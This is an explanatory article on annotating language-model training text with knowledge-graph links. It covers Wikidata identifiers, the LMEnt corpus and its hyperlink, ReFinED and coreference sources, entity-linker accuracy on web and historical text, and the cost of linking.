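# Linking language models' training text to knowledge-graph entities and facts

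## What does a plain-text training corpus leave out?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It learns to do so from a training corpus, a body of text that often runs to trillions of words for the largest models. Nearly all of it is plain text, a sequence of characters with nothing attached. It does not record which person, place or thing a word refers to, or which fact a phrase states, so readers work this out for themselves, mostly without noticing.

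A linked corpus records what the text refers to by tying stretches of it to entries in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places, organisations, works and other things. The word "Buffalo" can then carry the identifier of a city in New York State in one sentence and that of a football team in the next. Some linked corpora also mark the facts stated in the text. Researchers have trained models with such links since 2016, mainly hoping that the models would make fewer factual errors and that people could find and correct the errors that remained. How much the links can add depends on what a model already learns from the words alone.

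### Predicting the next token

The unit that a model reads and predicts is the token, a word or a part of a word. A frequent word usually makes one token. A rare name falls into several pieces, and since the vocabulary contains all the pieces, even a surname that never occurred in training has a spelling in tokens. At each point in a text the model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, use the chain rule of probability to get from these single steps to the probability of a whole text. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens,

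$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that this product grows for the text in the corpus. In practice programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and training brings down the loss, $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$.

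Perplexity, the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts text held back from training, comes from the same product. It is the inverse of the text's probability, adjusted for length by taking the $T$-th root:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = p(x)^{-1/T}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with only three words, "red", "blue" and "green", and a test text that reads "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 assigns the text a probability of $(1/3)^5$. Its perplexity is 3, which is equivalent to choosing among three equally likely words at every step. A second model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each, so the text has a probability of $0.8^4 \times 0.1 = 0.04096$ and the perplexity is 1.89. Perplexity is much higher on real text. Simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* had a perplexity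 of 962 when they ignored context, 170 when they used one preceding word and 109 when they used two. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, which complicates comparisons when a model can draw on a separate stock of entity names.

The calculation doesn't take into account what "red" refers to. The two models would score 3 and 1.89 whether the word referred to a colour throughout, or to a wine in the first four places and never to a colour.

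### Knowledge graphs and identifiers

A knowledge graph, by contrast, is built around the things that names refer to. *Barack's Wife Hillary* (Logan et al., 2019), one of the main early works on training with linked text, defines a knowledge graph as a set of triples, each joining one entity to another by a named relation, as in (Super Mario Land, publisher, Nintendo). Entities are the nodes, and relations are the labelled lines between them. The paper adds that real graphs are more complicated than this definition. Some relations lead to a number or a date, some facts carry further details of their own, and an entity usually has a list of aliases, the strings that can stand for it.

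Most of this work uses Wikidata, a multilingual graph database that the Wikimedia Foundation hosts and volunteers edit. It had 1.65 billion statements as of early 2025, according to EncycloReader's copy of Wikipedia's article on it. Every item has a unique, permanent identifier called a QID, which is the letter Q followed by a number. The writer Douglas Adams, for example, is Q42. Relations have identifiers that begin with P. *Structured, linked, open data*, a University of Edinburgh guide to Wikidata, calls P31, "instance of", the most important because it states what kind of thing an item is. A statement's value can be another item, which links the items into a graph.

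The numbers in these identifiers have no meaning in themselves, which is useful. A label such as "Douglas Adams" belongs to particular languages and may fit several people, while Q42 refers to the same person in every language. The names of the city of Buffalo (Q40435) and its football team, the Buffalo Bills (Q221626), overlap as text, but their identifiers share only the initial Q.

### An objective without entities

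A knowledge-graph triple represents entities and the relation between them, but the language model's training objective has no term for either. It only trains the model to predict each token from the tokens before it.

One can write down what such a term would look like. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be an annotation of the text, a list that gives for every token the entity it refers to, if there is one. Logan and colleagues treat the probability of the bare text as a sum over all the annotations it could have:

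$$p(x) = \sum_{\mathcal{E}} p(x, \mathcal{E})$$

Training on plain text raises only the probability of the text, $p(x)$. Suppose two models each give the token "Buffalo" a probability of 0.02 at some point in an article. The first assigns 0.019 of this to the reading in which "Buffalo" is the team and 0.001 to the reading in which it is the city, and the second does the reverse. Both have a loss of $-\log 0.02$, or about 3.9, at that token, although one of them gives most of its probability to the wrong reading. An ordinary model need not divide its probability between readings in this way, but if it did, the loss at that token would not reflect it. A model trained on a linked corpus can instead be trained to raise the joint probability of the text and its entities, $p(x, \mathcal{E})$, in which case predicting the right word with the wrong entity raises the loss.

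Tokens also don't correspond to entities in a simple way that would make the extra term unnecessary. "Super Mario Land" takes at least three tokens, and those tokens appear in many other names and phrases.

### One name, two Buffalos

A single article can use the same name for different entities. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025), which annotates all of English Wikipedia with QIDs, illustrates this with the article on the quarterback Josh Allen. The article introduces Allen as a player for the Buffalo Bills, describes what he achieved "During his Buffalo tenure", where "Buffalo" means the team, and later mentions his work for a children's hospital in Buffalo, the city.

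| Words in the article | Referent | QID |
|---|---|---|
| "Buffalo Bills" | the football team | Q221626 |
| "Buffalo", in the phrase about his tenure | the football team | Q221626 |
| "the team" | the football team | Q221626 |
| "Buffalo", where the hospital is | the city | Q40435 |

A model trained on the plain article receives the same string for the second and fourth of these mentions (spans of text that refer to an entity). This is a mild case, since the team and the city are closely related. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* that "Washington" can be a US state, a capital city or George Washington. A sentence containing the name means something quite different in each case.

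The opposite problem, in which many strings refer to one entity, is at least as common. Text about the Buffalo Bills also calls them "the Bills", "the team" and "their". Gottesman and colleagues found mentions of the city of Buffalo that include "the Queen City", "this city", "a town on the banks of Lake Erie" and "his hometown". A list of aliases can include "the Queen City", but it can't usefully include "his hometown", because the place that phrase refers to depends on who "his" refers to.

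According to Jurafsky and Martin, a writer introduces a new person with a long, explicit expression, such as "Victoria Chen, CFO of Megabucks Banking", and then tends to use shorter ones, such as "the 38-year-old" or "she", as the person becomes familiar. Much of the information about a person in a document therefore appears beside words that, on their own, could refer to anybody. Coreference resolution groups the mentions that refer to the same person, but even a perfect grouping doesn't establish which Victoria Chen the document is about. A further step, entity linking, assigns the group to an entry in a graph.

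Searching a corpus for an entity by name can miss passages that use its other names and return passages about different entities that share the name. Adding more names to fix the first problem makes the second worse. Gottesman and colleagues compared search methods for 1,000 entities in their Wikipedia text, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, to judge whether each passage really mentioned the entity. With a case-sensitive search for the entity's main name, precision (the share of correct results) fell to 84% as they included more results. When they ignored case and added Wikidata aliases to catch more mentions, it fell to 27%. Retrieval by QID, Wikidata's identifier for an entity, stayed at 97% or above. Wikipedia text favours QIDs because its editors have already linked many mentions by hand, but that does not explain the low precision with aliases. English names are too ambiguous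 for a longer list of them to identify an entity reliably.

### A year that states a fact

Text can also leave out the relation. The running example in Logan and colleagues' paper begins "Super Mario Land is a 1989 side-scrolling platform video game" and goes on to name Nintendo as developer and publisher and the Game Boy as the console. The word "published" links the game to Nintendo, but no word marks 1989 as the publication date. Wikidata has a triple with the relation "publication date" and the value 21 April 1989, of which the sentence gives only the year. English readers know that a year before "video game" is the year of release, while a year before "Bordeaux" is the year of the harvest and a year before "graduate" is the year of the degree.

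Similarly, the word "their" before "Game Boy" conveys that the console is Nintendo's own without any verb for making or selling. "Game Boy" fits two triples, since it is both the platform on which Super Mario Land runs and a product that Nintendo manufactures. Logan and colleagues attach both triples to the mention, although they consider only the platform relevant here. Careful readers might disagree on whether the writer meant to state that Nintendo manufactures the console, so there may be no single right way to annotate that fact.

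### Links lost on the way

Some of the missing information was in the source pages, such as the addresses behind hyperlinks. In Wikipedia, these addresses lead to other articles, which have their own items in Wikidata. The structured edition of Wikipedia from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data service, keeps the addresses. For example, its entry for Josephine Baker lists each paragraph's links next to the text, so "Siren of the Tropics" comes with the address of the article about that film. Wikimedia's plain edition, on the dataset site Hugging Face, drops the link addresses from the text and gives each article four fields: an identifier, a web address, a title and the text.

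WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles that researchers long used to compare language models, lost its links the same way. Its makers told Logan and colleagues that they had collected the articles through a Wikipedia interface that returns text without links.

Pages from the open web lose information when software converts their HTML into text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that corpus makers usually run a single extraction program on every page. Among large open corpora, FineWeb uses trafilatura, DCLM uses resiliparse and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. These programs are meant to remove menus, hidden elements and styling that nobody wants a model to learn, but they tend to remove link addresses too. Trafilatura, for example, keeps tables and readers' comments by default but keeps link addresses only if the user asks for them, according to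 its *With Python* documentation.

Li and colleagues did not test whether losing links harms a model, but they did test the effect of losing tables, which extraction can also destroy. They trained models with seven billion weights on mixtures in which a fifth of the data consisted of pages with tables, then asked questions about Wikipedia tables. The score was 11.9 with resiliparse, which preserves tables as spaced columns, 3.7 with trafilatura, which sometimes loses the contents of cells, and 1.6 with jusText, which mostly deletes tables. The three extractors came out about equal on standard tests of language understanding, so those tests alone would not have revealed the difference. Other losses during extraction could plausibly go unnoticed too, though a link address by itself is much less informative than a table, which holds text that a model can read directly.

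Keeping every hyperlink would restore only part of the missing information. Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking an entity at its first mention in an article, which leaves later mentions such as "Buffalo" and "the team" unlinked. Links also identify entities but not the relations between them, so a link on "1989" would lead only to an article about the year.

### Unrecorded and uninferable

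Context often allows one to infer what the text does not record. A reader of the Allen article can tell that "Buffalo" in "his Buffalo tenure" means the team, because a quarterback has a tenure with a team.

Working out what a pronoun refers to may take a good deal of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin discuss a well-known pair of sentences in which a city council denied demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Grammatically, "they" could be either group in both sentences. People choose the council in the first and the demonstrators in the second, using what they know about councils and demonstrations.

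Next-token training indirectly encourages a model to work out what words refer to. A model that has in effect read "Buffalo" as a team will give "playoff" a higher probability a few words later than one that has read it as a city, so its loss will be lower when "playoff" appears. Current models, trained on billions of sentences, are good at this. But the training data can favour one reading over another only when the two readings lead to different predictions about the words that follow. The corpus also doesn't record which entity a word refers to, so neither the training program nor a person checking the model later can use it to look up the correct reading.

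Inference can also fail. Jurafsky and Martin cite a translation system that used "he" for a female professor in a Spanish news article. The original sentence had no pronoun, as is normal in Spanish, and the clue to her sex was in an earlier sentence.

Preparing text for training can separate a mention from the words that identify it. Programs cut long documents into chunks, and a model processes each chunk separately. In the version that Gottesman and colleagues prepared, the Allen article is split into two chunks. The first gives his full name and profession, while the second, which mentions the hospital, calls him "Allen". They met a harder case when they had mentions judged one passage at a time. One passage referred to Donald Trump only in the phrase "his Mexico City Policy". His name appears earlier in the document, so the referent of "his" is obvious from the full text but difficult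 to identify from the passage alone.

Philosophers have a related dispute, set out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), over whether a language model's words refer to anything. Sceptics hold that a model learns only from linguistic form, whereas meaning requires a relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. Externalists reply that reference does not depend on what goes on inside a speaker's head. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that the strings in a corpus have natural histories, in that people wrote them to talk about real things, and that this may be enough to connect a model's words with those things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* finds this appeal to history powerful but thin, because it risks reducing reference to a causal line from an output back through the training data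 to some object.

The case for linked corpora does not depend on whether externalists are right about reference. If they are, "Buffalo" in a model's output refers to the team because of how sportswriters have used the word, but the training file does not record that history. Someone who wants to count a corpus's statements about the team, or find the false ones, still needs entity identifiers.

### "PlayStation" for "Game Boy"

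Logan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that standard corpora consist only of text and are therefore "unable to describe which entities or facts each token is referring to". To show why this matters, they first trained an AWD-LSTM, a neural network that was among the strong language models of the time, on WikiText-2 and gave it the Super Mario Land sentence as context. The network assigned a higher probability to "PlayStation" than to "Game Boy", although the training corpus contained that exact sentence.

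A neural language model trained on plain text has one probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, and it predicts the name of a console in the same way as "the" or "of". In a sentence about Super Mario Land, the model had apparently learned that the name of a games console belongs in a certain position, but its choice of console depended on a few occurrences among some two million tokens. It did not store the fact that Super Mario Land runs on the Game Boy as a separate item that it could look up.

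The example is limited evidence for adding links. It covers one sentence, which the researchers picked because it makes their point, and one network that is tiny by present standards. It also does not show why the network failed. The network may have failed because it had no record that "Game Boy" is an entity with a relation to the game. Or it may have been too small, and the fact may have appeared too rarely in its training text, in which case a larger network trained on more text would have succeeded without links. Distinguishing these explanations requires training the same model on the same text with and without links.

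### Links without running text

Text linked to a knowledge graph already existed in 2019, in datasets for relation extraction, the task of identifying a fact stated in a sentence. A typical item in such a dataset consists of a sentence, two entities marked in it, and the name of the relation between them, for instance a sentence about Super Mario Land and Nintendo with the label "publisher". These annotations supply what plain text lacks, but Logan and colleagues rejected the datasets for training a language model because the sentences are unconnected and give too little context.

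A language model has to continue a document, and much of what it must learn is how sentences relate to each other. "She was born in Warsaw" is easy to interpret in an article about Marie Curie, but without the article, "she" could be any woman from Warsaw. A collection of single sentences also doesn't show how names gradually get shorter, how an entity returns after three paragraphs, or how writers choose which fact to mention next given those already mentioned. A model trained on such a collection would treat every entity as newly introduced.

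Datasets for generating text from tables come closer, since they pair a small table of facts with a short passage that expresses them. But someone has already chosen those facts, and Logan and colleagues wanted a model that selects relevant facts from a large graph as it generates text. This required whole articles with links throughout, so they built Linked WikiText-2, a version of WikiText-2 with its entity mentions and many of its facts linked to Wikidata.

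Gottesman and colleagues noted in 2025 that the text used to train models still rarely comes with records of where specific knowledge appears. Researchers studying how a model learns a fact had mostly either used invented facts, so that they could control every occurrence, or searched the text for strings.

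## How are entity links added to a training corpus?

People can link text to a knowledge graph by hand, but only in small amounts. *CADEL* (Higashiyama, Ideuchi and Utiyama, 2026) presents a hand-annotated corpus of 160 Japanese government documents, mainly white papers and public-relations magazines, with 8,082 mentions. English Wikipedia, which is small for a language-model training corpus, contains hundreds of millions of mentions. Makers of large linked corpora therefore use hyperlinks placed by Wikipedia's editors, programs that link names to a graph, and coreference resolution for expressions such as "the team" and "their". Gottesman and colleagues combined all three in LMEnt, their annotated copy of English Wikipedia.

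### Hyperlinks

Wikipedia's hyperlinks can serve as entity annotations, though editors added them for another purpose, because a program can look up the QID of the article each link leads to. Gottesman and colleagues extracted the link addresses from Wikipedia's raw files, which still contain them, and obtained 115 million mentions. They treat these links as certain, so for a mention $m$ and a QID $q$, the score $H(m,q)$ is 1 if a hyperlink on $m$ leads to the article about $q$, and 0 otherwise.

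Wikipedia's hyperlinks are reliable but sparse, because editors usually link only the first mention in an article. Spasojevic, Bhargava and Hu (2017), in *DAWT*, used rules to add more links to Wikipedia in six languages. They collected the phrases that can refer to each entity from link texts, article titles and lists of aliases, and removed those too unlike the rest, such as "our" for the USA. Their program then linked each phrase in an article to a candidate entity that editors had already linked there or, if there was none, to the candidate that most often appears alongside the linked entities. The result had 4.8 times as many links as the original articles, including 360 million in English.

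The rule works well when an article uses a phrase for only one entity, but it has little basis for choosing a link in the Josh Allen article, where "Buffalo" refers to two. Spasojevic and colleagues also restricted their graph to about a million of the most important entities, so most rare ones could not receive a link. According to Higashiyama and colleagues, a later dataset, DaMuEL, also used rules to extend Wikipedia's links to subsequent mentions, in 53 languages. They caution that such automatically built datasets do not always include an evaluation of their quality.

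### Entity linkers

An entity linker is a program that can work on text without hyperlinks. It detects mentions (mention detection), shortlists possible entries for each one (candidate generation), and then uses the context to choose from the shortlist (disambiguation).

The shortlist is necessary because the graph has millions of entries and comparing each one carefully would take too long. Counts of how often people have used a name for each entity are a good start. In the data of Spasojevic and colleagues, capitalized "Apple" refers to the company in 87.8% of cases, and lowercase "apple" refers to the fruit in 85.3%. "Tesla" is harder because it refers to the inventor in 49.5% of cases, the car maker in 24.5% and a rock band in 13.9%. A program that always chose the most common meaning would be wrong about half the time. These counts date from January 2017, and the car maker's share has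 presumably grown since.

For LMEnt, Gottesman and colleagues used ReFinED, a 2022 linker that performs all the steps. It uses the language model RoBERTa to turn the mention and its context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It does the same with a short description of each candidate (the title and first sentence of its Wikipedia article) and chooses the candidate whose vector fits best. ReFinED also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which LMEnt uses unchanged as the entity-linking score $EL(m,q)$. For "Buffalo" in the sentence about the children's hospital, the city's score is 0.98. Because the descriptions are separate from the linker's weights, the researchers could replace them with descriptions from their own copy of Wikipedia and link to new entities without retraining ReFinED. ReFinED found 203 million mentions.

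Some linked corpora stop at this point. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for wikitext_linked* describes linked versions of WikiText-2 and the larger WikiText-103, which has over 100 million tokens. Another linker, entity-fishing, added the links to Wikipedia pages. The card has no accuracy figures, but one of its examples shows errors in the annotation. In "It is closely related to the American lobster , H. americanus .", only "American lobster" has a link. "It" and the Latin name have none, although the Latin name refers to the same species as "American lobster". The annotation also mislabels the lobster's subject area as "Enterprise".

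### How "the team" gets a QID

LMEnt uses Maverick, a coreference resolution program, to cover words such as "It". Maverick sorts an article's mentions into clusters. In the Josh Allen article, one cluster contains "Buffalo Bills", "the Bills", "Buffalo", "the team" and "their". Some of these mentions already have a QID from a hyperlink or from ReFinED, and LMEnt can assign the same QID to the others.

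Clusters are not always so tidy. A later mention of the hospital, "the hospital", shares a cluster with "John R. Oishei Children's Hospital in Buffalo", and this longer phrase contains links to two entities, the hospital and the city. Gottesman and colleagues resolve such cases partly by comparing spellings. If $L$ is the length of the longest string of characters that two mentions share, and $|m|$ and $|m'|$ are the lengths of the mentions, their similarity formula simplifies to

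$$\text{sim}(m,m') = \frac{2L}{|m|+|m'|}$$

The coreference score of $m$ for an entity $q$ is then the best support that any linked mention $m'$ in the cluster provides:

$$C(m,q) = \max_{m'} \; \text{sim}(m,m') \cdot s(m',q)$$

where $s$ is the hyperlink or entity-linking score of $m'$. Ignoring capitals, "the hospital" shares nine characters with "John R. Oishei Children's Hospital", namely the word "hospital" and the space before it. The mentions have 12 and 34 characters, so the similarity is 18/46, or 0.39. With "Buffalo" it shares only the letters "al", which gives 4/19, or 0.21. The hospital therefore scores higher than the city.

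Spelling is no help with "the team" or "their", so a second score applies to the whole cluster. For each entity, every mention in the cluster contributes its hyperlink, entity-linking or spelling-based score. Adding up these contributions gives the entity's total support $S(q)$, and a softmax, a standard formula for turning totals into shares, then gives

$$CC(q) = \frac{e^{S(q)}}{\sum_{q'} e^{S(q')}}$$

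For example, if the team had a total of 3 and the city a total of 1, the team's share would be 0.88. Each mention contributes only one score, even if several sources found it. The researchers had tried combining the sources, but then one mention found by several sources could outweigh several mentions found by only one source each.

In the actual cluster, only the Buffalo Bills have any support, so "the team" gets Q221626 with a score of 1.0. An entity with no competitors in its cluster always scores 1.0, even if its support is weak. If ReFinED linked one name to the wrong entity and nothing else in the cluster had a link, that entity would also score 1.0, and every pronoun in the cluster would be linked to it.

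Maverick needed changes before it could process all of Wikipedia because its memory use grew steeply with text length, reaching 40 to 50 gigabytes for a 15,000-token article. The researchers replaced its core with a more memory-efficient version and ran it on stretches of up to 50,000 tokens. A longer article can have two clusters for one person, and each cluster's QID must then come from its own linked names.

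### From articles to a searchable corpus

Gottesman and colleagues annotated each article in full before dividing it into the chunks a model trains on, so "Allen" in the second chunk of his article can still receive the right QID. They also changed the usual way of cutting text so that a chunk never combines text from different articles or splits a mention. If a cut would fall inside a mention, the chunk ends just before the mention and padding fills the remaining space.

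LMEnt's models train on ordinary plain text without the entity links. The QIDs are stored in a separate record attached to each chunk. An index lists all the chunks that mention a given QID, and because the order of chunks in training is known, the index can also be used to find the training steps that included a mention of that entity.

The corpus has 3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million chunks. It contains about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million different entities, or roughly one mention for every nine tokens. The paper's introduction gives 7.3 million as the number of entity annotations, but its table of statistics lists it as the number of different entities. Hyperlinks account for 115 million mentions, ReFinED for 203 million and coreference for 310 million. These add up to more than 400 million because several sources often find the same mention.

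Only about 4.3 million of the entities have at least one hyperlink, according to the same table. The remaining three million apparently entered the corpus through ReFinED alone, since coreference can only pass on QIDs supplied by another source. The accuracy of their annotations therefore depends on ReFinED.

### Testing the index

The high precision of search by QID comes from tests of this index. Precision doesn't measure how much a method misses, so Gottesman and colleagues also counted correct results. They used the same 1,000 entities, which range from rarely to very frequently linked. If a method returned more than 100 chunks, they sampled 100 at random. A method won if Gemini accepted more of its chunks than of the other method's.

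Search by QID did better than string search for between 66.3% and 80.4% of the entities, depending on the string search used. Adding Wikidata's aliases to a string search again made it worse. For entities with a medium number of hyperlinks, QID search often did much better, finding at least 20 more correct chunks in 40% of cases. The differences were usually smaller for very frequent entities. Sampling somewhat limits what the comparison can show about these entities, because both methods usually return far more than 100 chunks for them, and the comparison then measures precision again.

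Using a language model, Gemini, as the judge seems defensible. Three graduate students judged 100 mentions with the same information as Gemini, and a statistical test indicated that Gemini was about as good as a randomly chosen student, or better. But Gemini and the students saw only a 130-character stretch of text around each mention, and were to accept the mention only if it contained the entity's name or a standard part of that name.

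These rules affect the most surprising result, which is that removing coreference as a source hardly changed the comparison. Gottesman and colleagues explain that chunks with only indirect mentions are difficult to judge, and under the rules a chunk that refers to the Bills only as "the team" should not count at all. The test could therefore hardly have shown a benefit from coreference, so the result doesn't show that a linked corpus can do without it.

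Of the other two sources, hyperlinks alone outperformed the full system for 33.3% of the entities, and ReFinED alone did so for 29.3%. Because ReFinED did nearly as well as the hyperlinks, which human editors had added, the researchers suggested applying their method to text without hyperlinks. But they tested ReFinED on Wikipedia text, the kind on which it was trained.

### Three errors in 112 mentions

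Gottesman and colleagues also checked a random sample of 112 mentions from the index by hand and found three errors, or 2.7%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to nearly 8%. An error rate of 2.7% across 400 million mentions would mean more than ten million wrong links. The sample contained only mentions that the index had returned, so the check doesn't measure how many the sources missed.

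| Words in the article | What they refer to | Linked to | ReFinED's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ansikte mot ansikte" | a work by the composer Massimo Di Gesu | Ingmar Bergman's film *Face to Face* | 0.96 |
| "George Kilroy" | a man who escaped from a farm with the outlaw Jack Donahue | a science-fiction short story | 0.91 |
| "March Ahead" | part of a Bangladeshi political slogan | the musical *Happy End* | 0.93 |

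All three phrases refer to something obscure that probably has no entry of its own, and ReFinED confidently linked each one to something else. The retrieval test accepted mentions with an entity-linking score of at least 0.6, but all three would have passed even a threshold of 0.9. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the remaining errors are not just cases where the linker was unsure.

### Text outside Wikipedia

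Most training text comes from the web, where links to Wikipedia are rare and the writing varies much more than on Wikipedia. In *LELA*, Haffoudhi, Dobričić and colleagues (2026) tested ReFinED on seven kinds of text, including news, job advertisements, film reviews and scientific abstracts. ReFinED's average F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of true mentions that a system finds and links correctly), was 66.1 out of 100. It scored 78.4 on news and 72.0 on job advertisements but only 23.8 on scientific abstracts.

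These scores are not directly comparable with LMEnt's 97% precision, because F1 also counts missed mentions and the precision test ignored low-scoring links. Still, running ReFinED on scientific papers would produce far poorer annotations than LMEnt's, with no hyperlinks to correct the worst mistakes.

Large language models can do better on some difficult text. In LELA, a system built by Haffoudhi and colleagues, one program finds the mentions, others shorten the list of candidates to ten, and a language model then reads the passage and picks one. LELA needs no training examples of linked text. Its average score of 65.7 is practically the same as ReFinED's, but on scientific abstracts it scored 41.6. That is a considerable improvement, though still too low for a corpus whose users need to rely on individual links.

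Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, examined the last two steps more closely. They supplied the correct mentions, so the scores exclude errors in finding them. Their baseline was VERBALIZED, a linker trained to retrieve and choose in one operation. They then had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose among VERBALIZED's 16 best candidates for each mention.

| Text | VERBALIZED | GPT-5.4-mini choosing |
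|---|---|---|
| News | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| Tweets | 78.9 | 89.0 |
| Reddit posts | 92.2 | 90.8 |
| General web pages | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Wikipedia | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| Obscure entities with a famous namesake | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Obscure entities with a distinctive name | 98.2 | 97.8 |
| Average of all nine test sets | 82.3 | 88.5 |

Web pages are the closest match to an ordinary training corpus, and about a fifth of the entity links on them are wrong even when the mentions are given. A larger model might do better. Better shortlists would also help, because a model can choose only from the candidates it is given, and VERBALIZED's 16 candidates included the right entity for only 87.4% of the mentions on web pages.

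The two rows on obscure entities help to explain why tail entities, those that are rarely mentioned, cause trouble. They are hard to link when they share a name with something famous, but easy when their names are distinctive. Polat and colleagues tried a simple keyword search called BM25 as an alternative source of candidates. For overshadowed entities, it ranked the right one first in only 12.3% of cases, but among the first 16 in 84.0%. The language model then had to choose from the candidates, and it sometimes chose wrongly. In several reports of football matches, the right answer was on the list, but the model linked "England" to the country when the context clearly indicated the national team, the same confusion as between Buffalo and the Bills.

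### Entities that are not in the graph

When the graph has no entry for a mention, a linker should return NIL, the label for "no entry". How often this happens depends on the text. In *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking*, Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) had two annotators link 2,370 mentions in nineteenth-century English music periodicals, and 30% had no entry in Wikidata. A linker that always chooses an entity can get at most 70% of these mentions right.

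The periodicals are also difficult because their entities are obscure and scanning errors have garbled 14% of the names. ReFinED scored 0.52, while a program that always answered NIL would score 0.31. Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion weights, scored 0.61. The later test by Haffoudhi and colleagues also used these periodicals but scored the systems differently, giving ReFinED 49 out of 100 and LELA 56.

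BLINK, another linker, matched Fabio Constantini, a musician mentioned in a text of 1824, with a Claudio Constantini born in 1983. Graciotti and colleagues added filters to BLINK that exclude candidates who are too young or of the wrong type, such as a building where the text refers to a person. The filters barely helped, raising the score from 0.52 to 0.54 in one version. The researchers then added a simple classifier, trained on historical newspapers, that uses BLINK's scores to decide whether to answer NIL, meaning that no entity matches. The score rose to 0.74, so most of the gain came from recognising when there was nothing to link to.

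Language models are not yet good at recognising when none of the candidate entities is correct. When the keyword search's candidates did not include the right entity, GPT-5.4-mini identified this in only 45% of cases on average, according to Polat and colleagues, and picked a wrong candidate in the rest. In these cases the entity had an entry that the search had missed, but the task is much the same when no entry exists. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) tested open language models on historical documents and found that they often linked entities absent from Wikidata to some Wikidata item. Asking a model first whether any candidate fits, and only then which one, caught more of the absent entities. However, on a dataset where absent entities were rare, this also led the model to reject many mentions that did have an entry, and the F1 for recognising absent entities was between 0.129 and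 0.167.

A wrong link does more harm in a training corpus than a missing one. A missing link leaves the text unchanged, but a wrong one can link a passage about someone else to Claudio Constantini, and anyone who later searches the corpus for statements about him will find that passage. A corpus maker may reasonably prefer a linker that returns NIL (no matching entity) too often, although tail entities would then lose links for some of their few mentions.

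### What counts as the right link

Part of the error in these scores arises because people do not fully agree on what should be linked. Higashiyama and colleagues describe a survey of 36 researchers on what an ideal linker should mark. Of these, 97% would link the title of a television programme, "Living with Michael Jackson", but only 56% would link the "he" in "he and his four siblings". On the stricter view that "he" should not be linked, most of LMEnt's coreference mentions are not entity links.

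Choosing the right entry for a mention can be as hard as identifying the mention. Companies change their names, so a mention of Asahi Glass may have to link to AGC, its current name. A text may also mention a stage performance of *A Midsummer Night's Dream* when only the play has an entry. *CADEL* marks such cases as "related" links, separate from exact ones. Even for exact links, agreement between annotators was as low as 0.83 F1 in a sample of ten documents.

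Similar doubts arose with the music periodicals. In a text from 1833, one annotator linked "the Court Magazine" to *La Belle Assemblée*, which had just merged into it, and the other chose NIL. Graciotti and colleagues settled on NIL because they regarded the magazines as distinct. A linker that chose *La Belle Assemblée* would be marked wrong, though many corpus users would find that link helpful. Scores in the eighties may therefore be close to the maximum possible on some texts. Such disagreements can't explain scores as low as 24 or 42 on scientific abstracts.

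### The cost of linking

ReFinED and Maverick took five days to annotate LMEnt's 3.6 billion tokens on eight H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. That is 960 chip-hours, which a university can afford. But Gottesman and colleagues note that their corpus is only about 0.09% of the size of the one used to train OLMo 2, an open language model from 2024. At the same speed, annotating the larger corpus would take over a million chip-hours, or about six weeks on a thousand chips. A company that trains large models could do this, but it would want evidence of a benefit first.

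Older methods need less computation. Spasojevic and colleagues annotated English Wikipedia without GPUs in 139.5 days of processor time, which can be divided among many ordinary machines. Linking with language models takes far more. In tests by Haffoudhi and colleagues, LELA generated three answers per mention with a 30-billion-parameter model. At that rate, LMEnt's 400 million mentions would require 1.2 billion answers.

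*Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) describes a compromise in which a fast traditional linker handles the easy mentions and a language model, which takes more computation, handles only the hard ones. Many mentions are easy. When Higashiyama and colleagues tried exact string matching and a few simple rules on the 6,939 names in their corpus, only about 1,240 remained difficult. But it is hard to tell which mentions are easy. A system that relied on ReFinED's confidence would have classed all three of LMEnt's sampled errors as easy.

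## How are facts attached to the words that state them?

An entity link on "Nintendo" identifies the company but doesn't record that the sentence names it as the publisher of Super Mario Land. Recording this fact requires a knowledge-graph triple and a decision about which words state it. Most makers of linked corpora have started with the triples in an existing graph and searched for text that mentions them. More recently, some have used language models to extract facts from the text. This finds facts that the graph lacks, but so far the extracted facts haven't included the graph's identifiers.

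### Distant supervision

Researchers call the search for known triples distant supervision. It labels text automatically by assuming that a passage states a fact when it mentions that fact's subject and object. If $E(s)$ is the set of entities that a sentence $s$ mentions, and $\mathcal{KG}$ is the set of triples in the graph, the sentence's labels are

$$L(s) = \{(a, r, b) \in \mathcal{KG} : a \in E(s),\; b \in E(s)\}$$

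Once a corpus has entity links, a program can find fact labels for a sentence by looking up each pair of its entities in the graph, without a person reading it.

The assumption is often right. Wikidata has a triple giving Warsaw as Marie Curie's place of birth, and many sentences that mention both are about her birth. But "Marie Curie travelled to Warsaw in 1932 to open the Radium Institute" mentions the same two entities, so distant supervision would label it as stating her birthplace. Errors like this are typical of the method because the formula has no term for the words between the two names, and those words determine which relation, if any, the sentence states.

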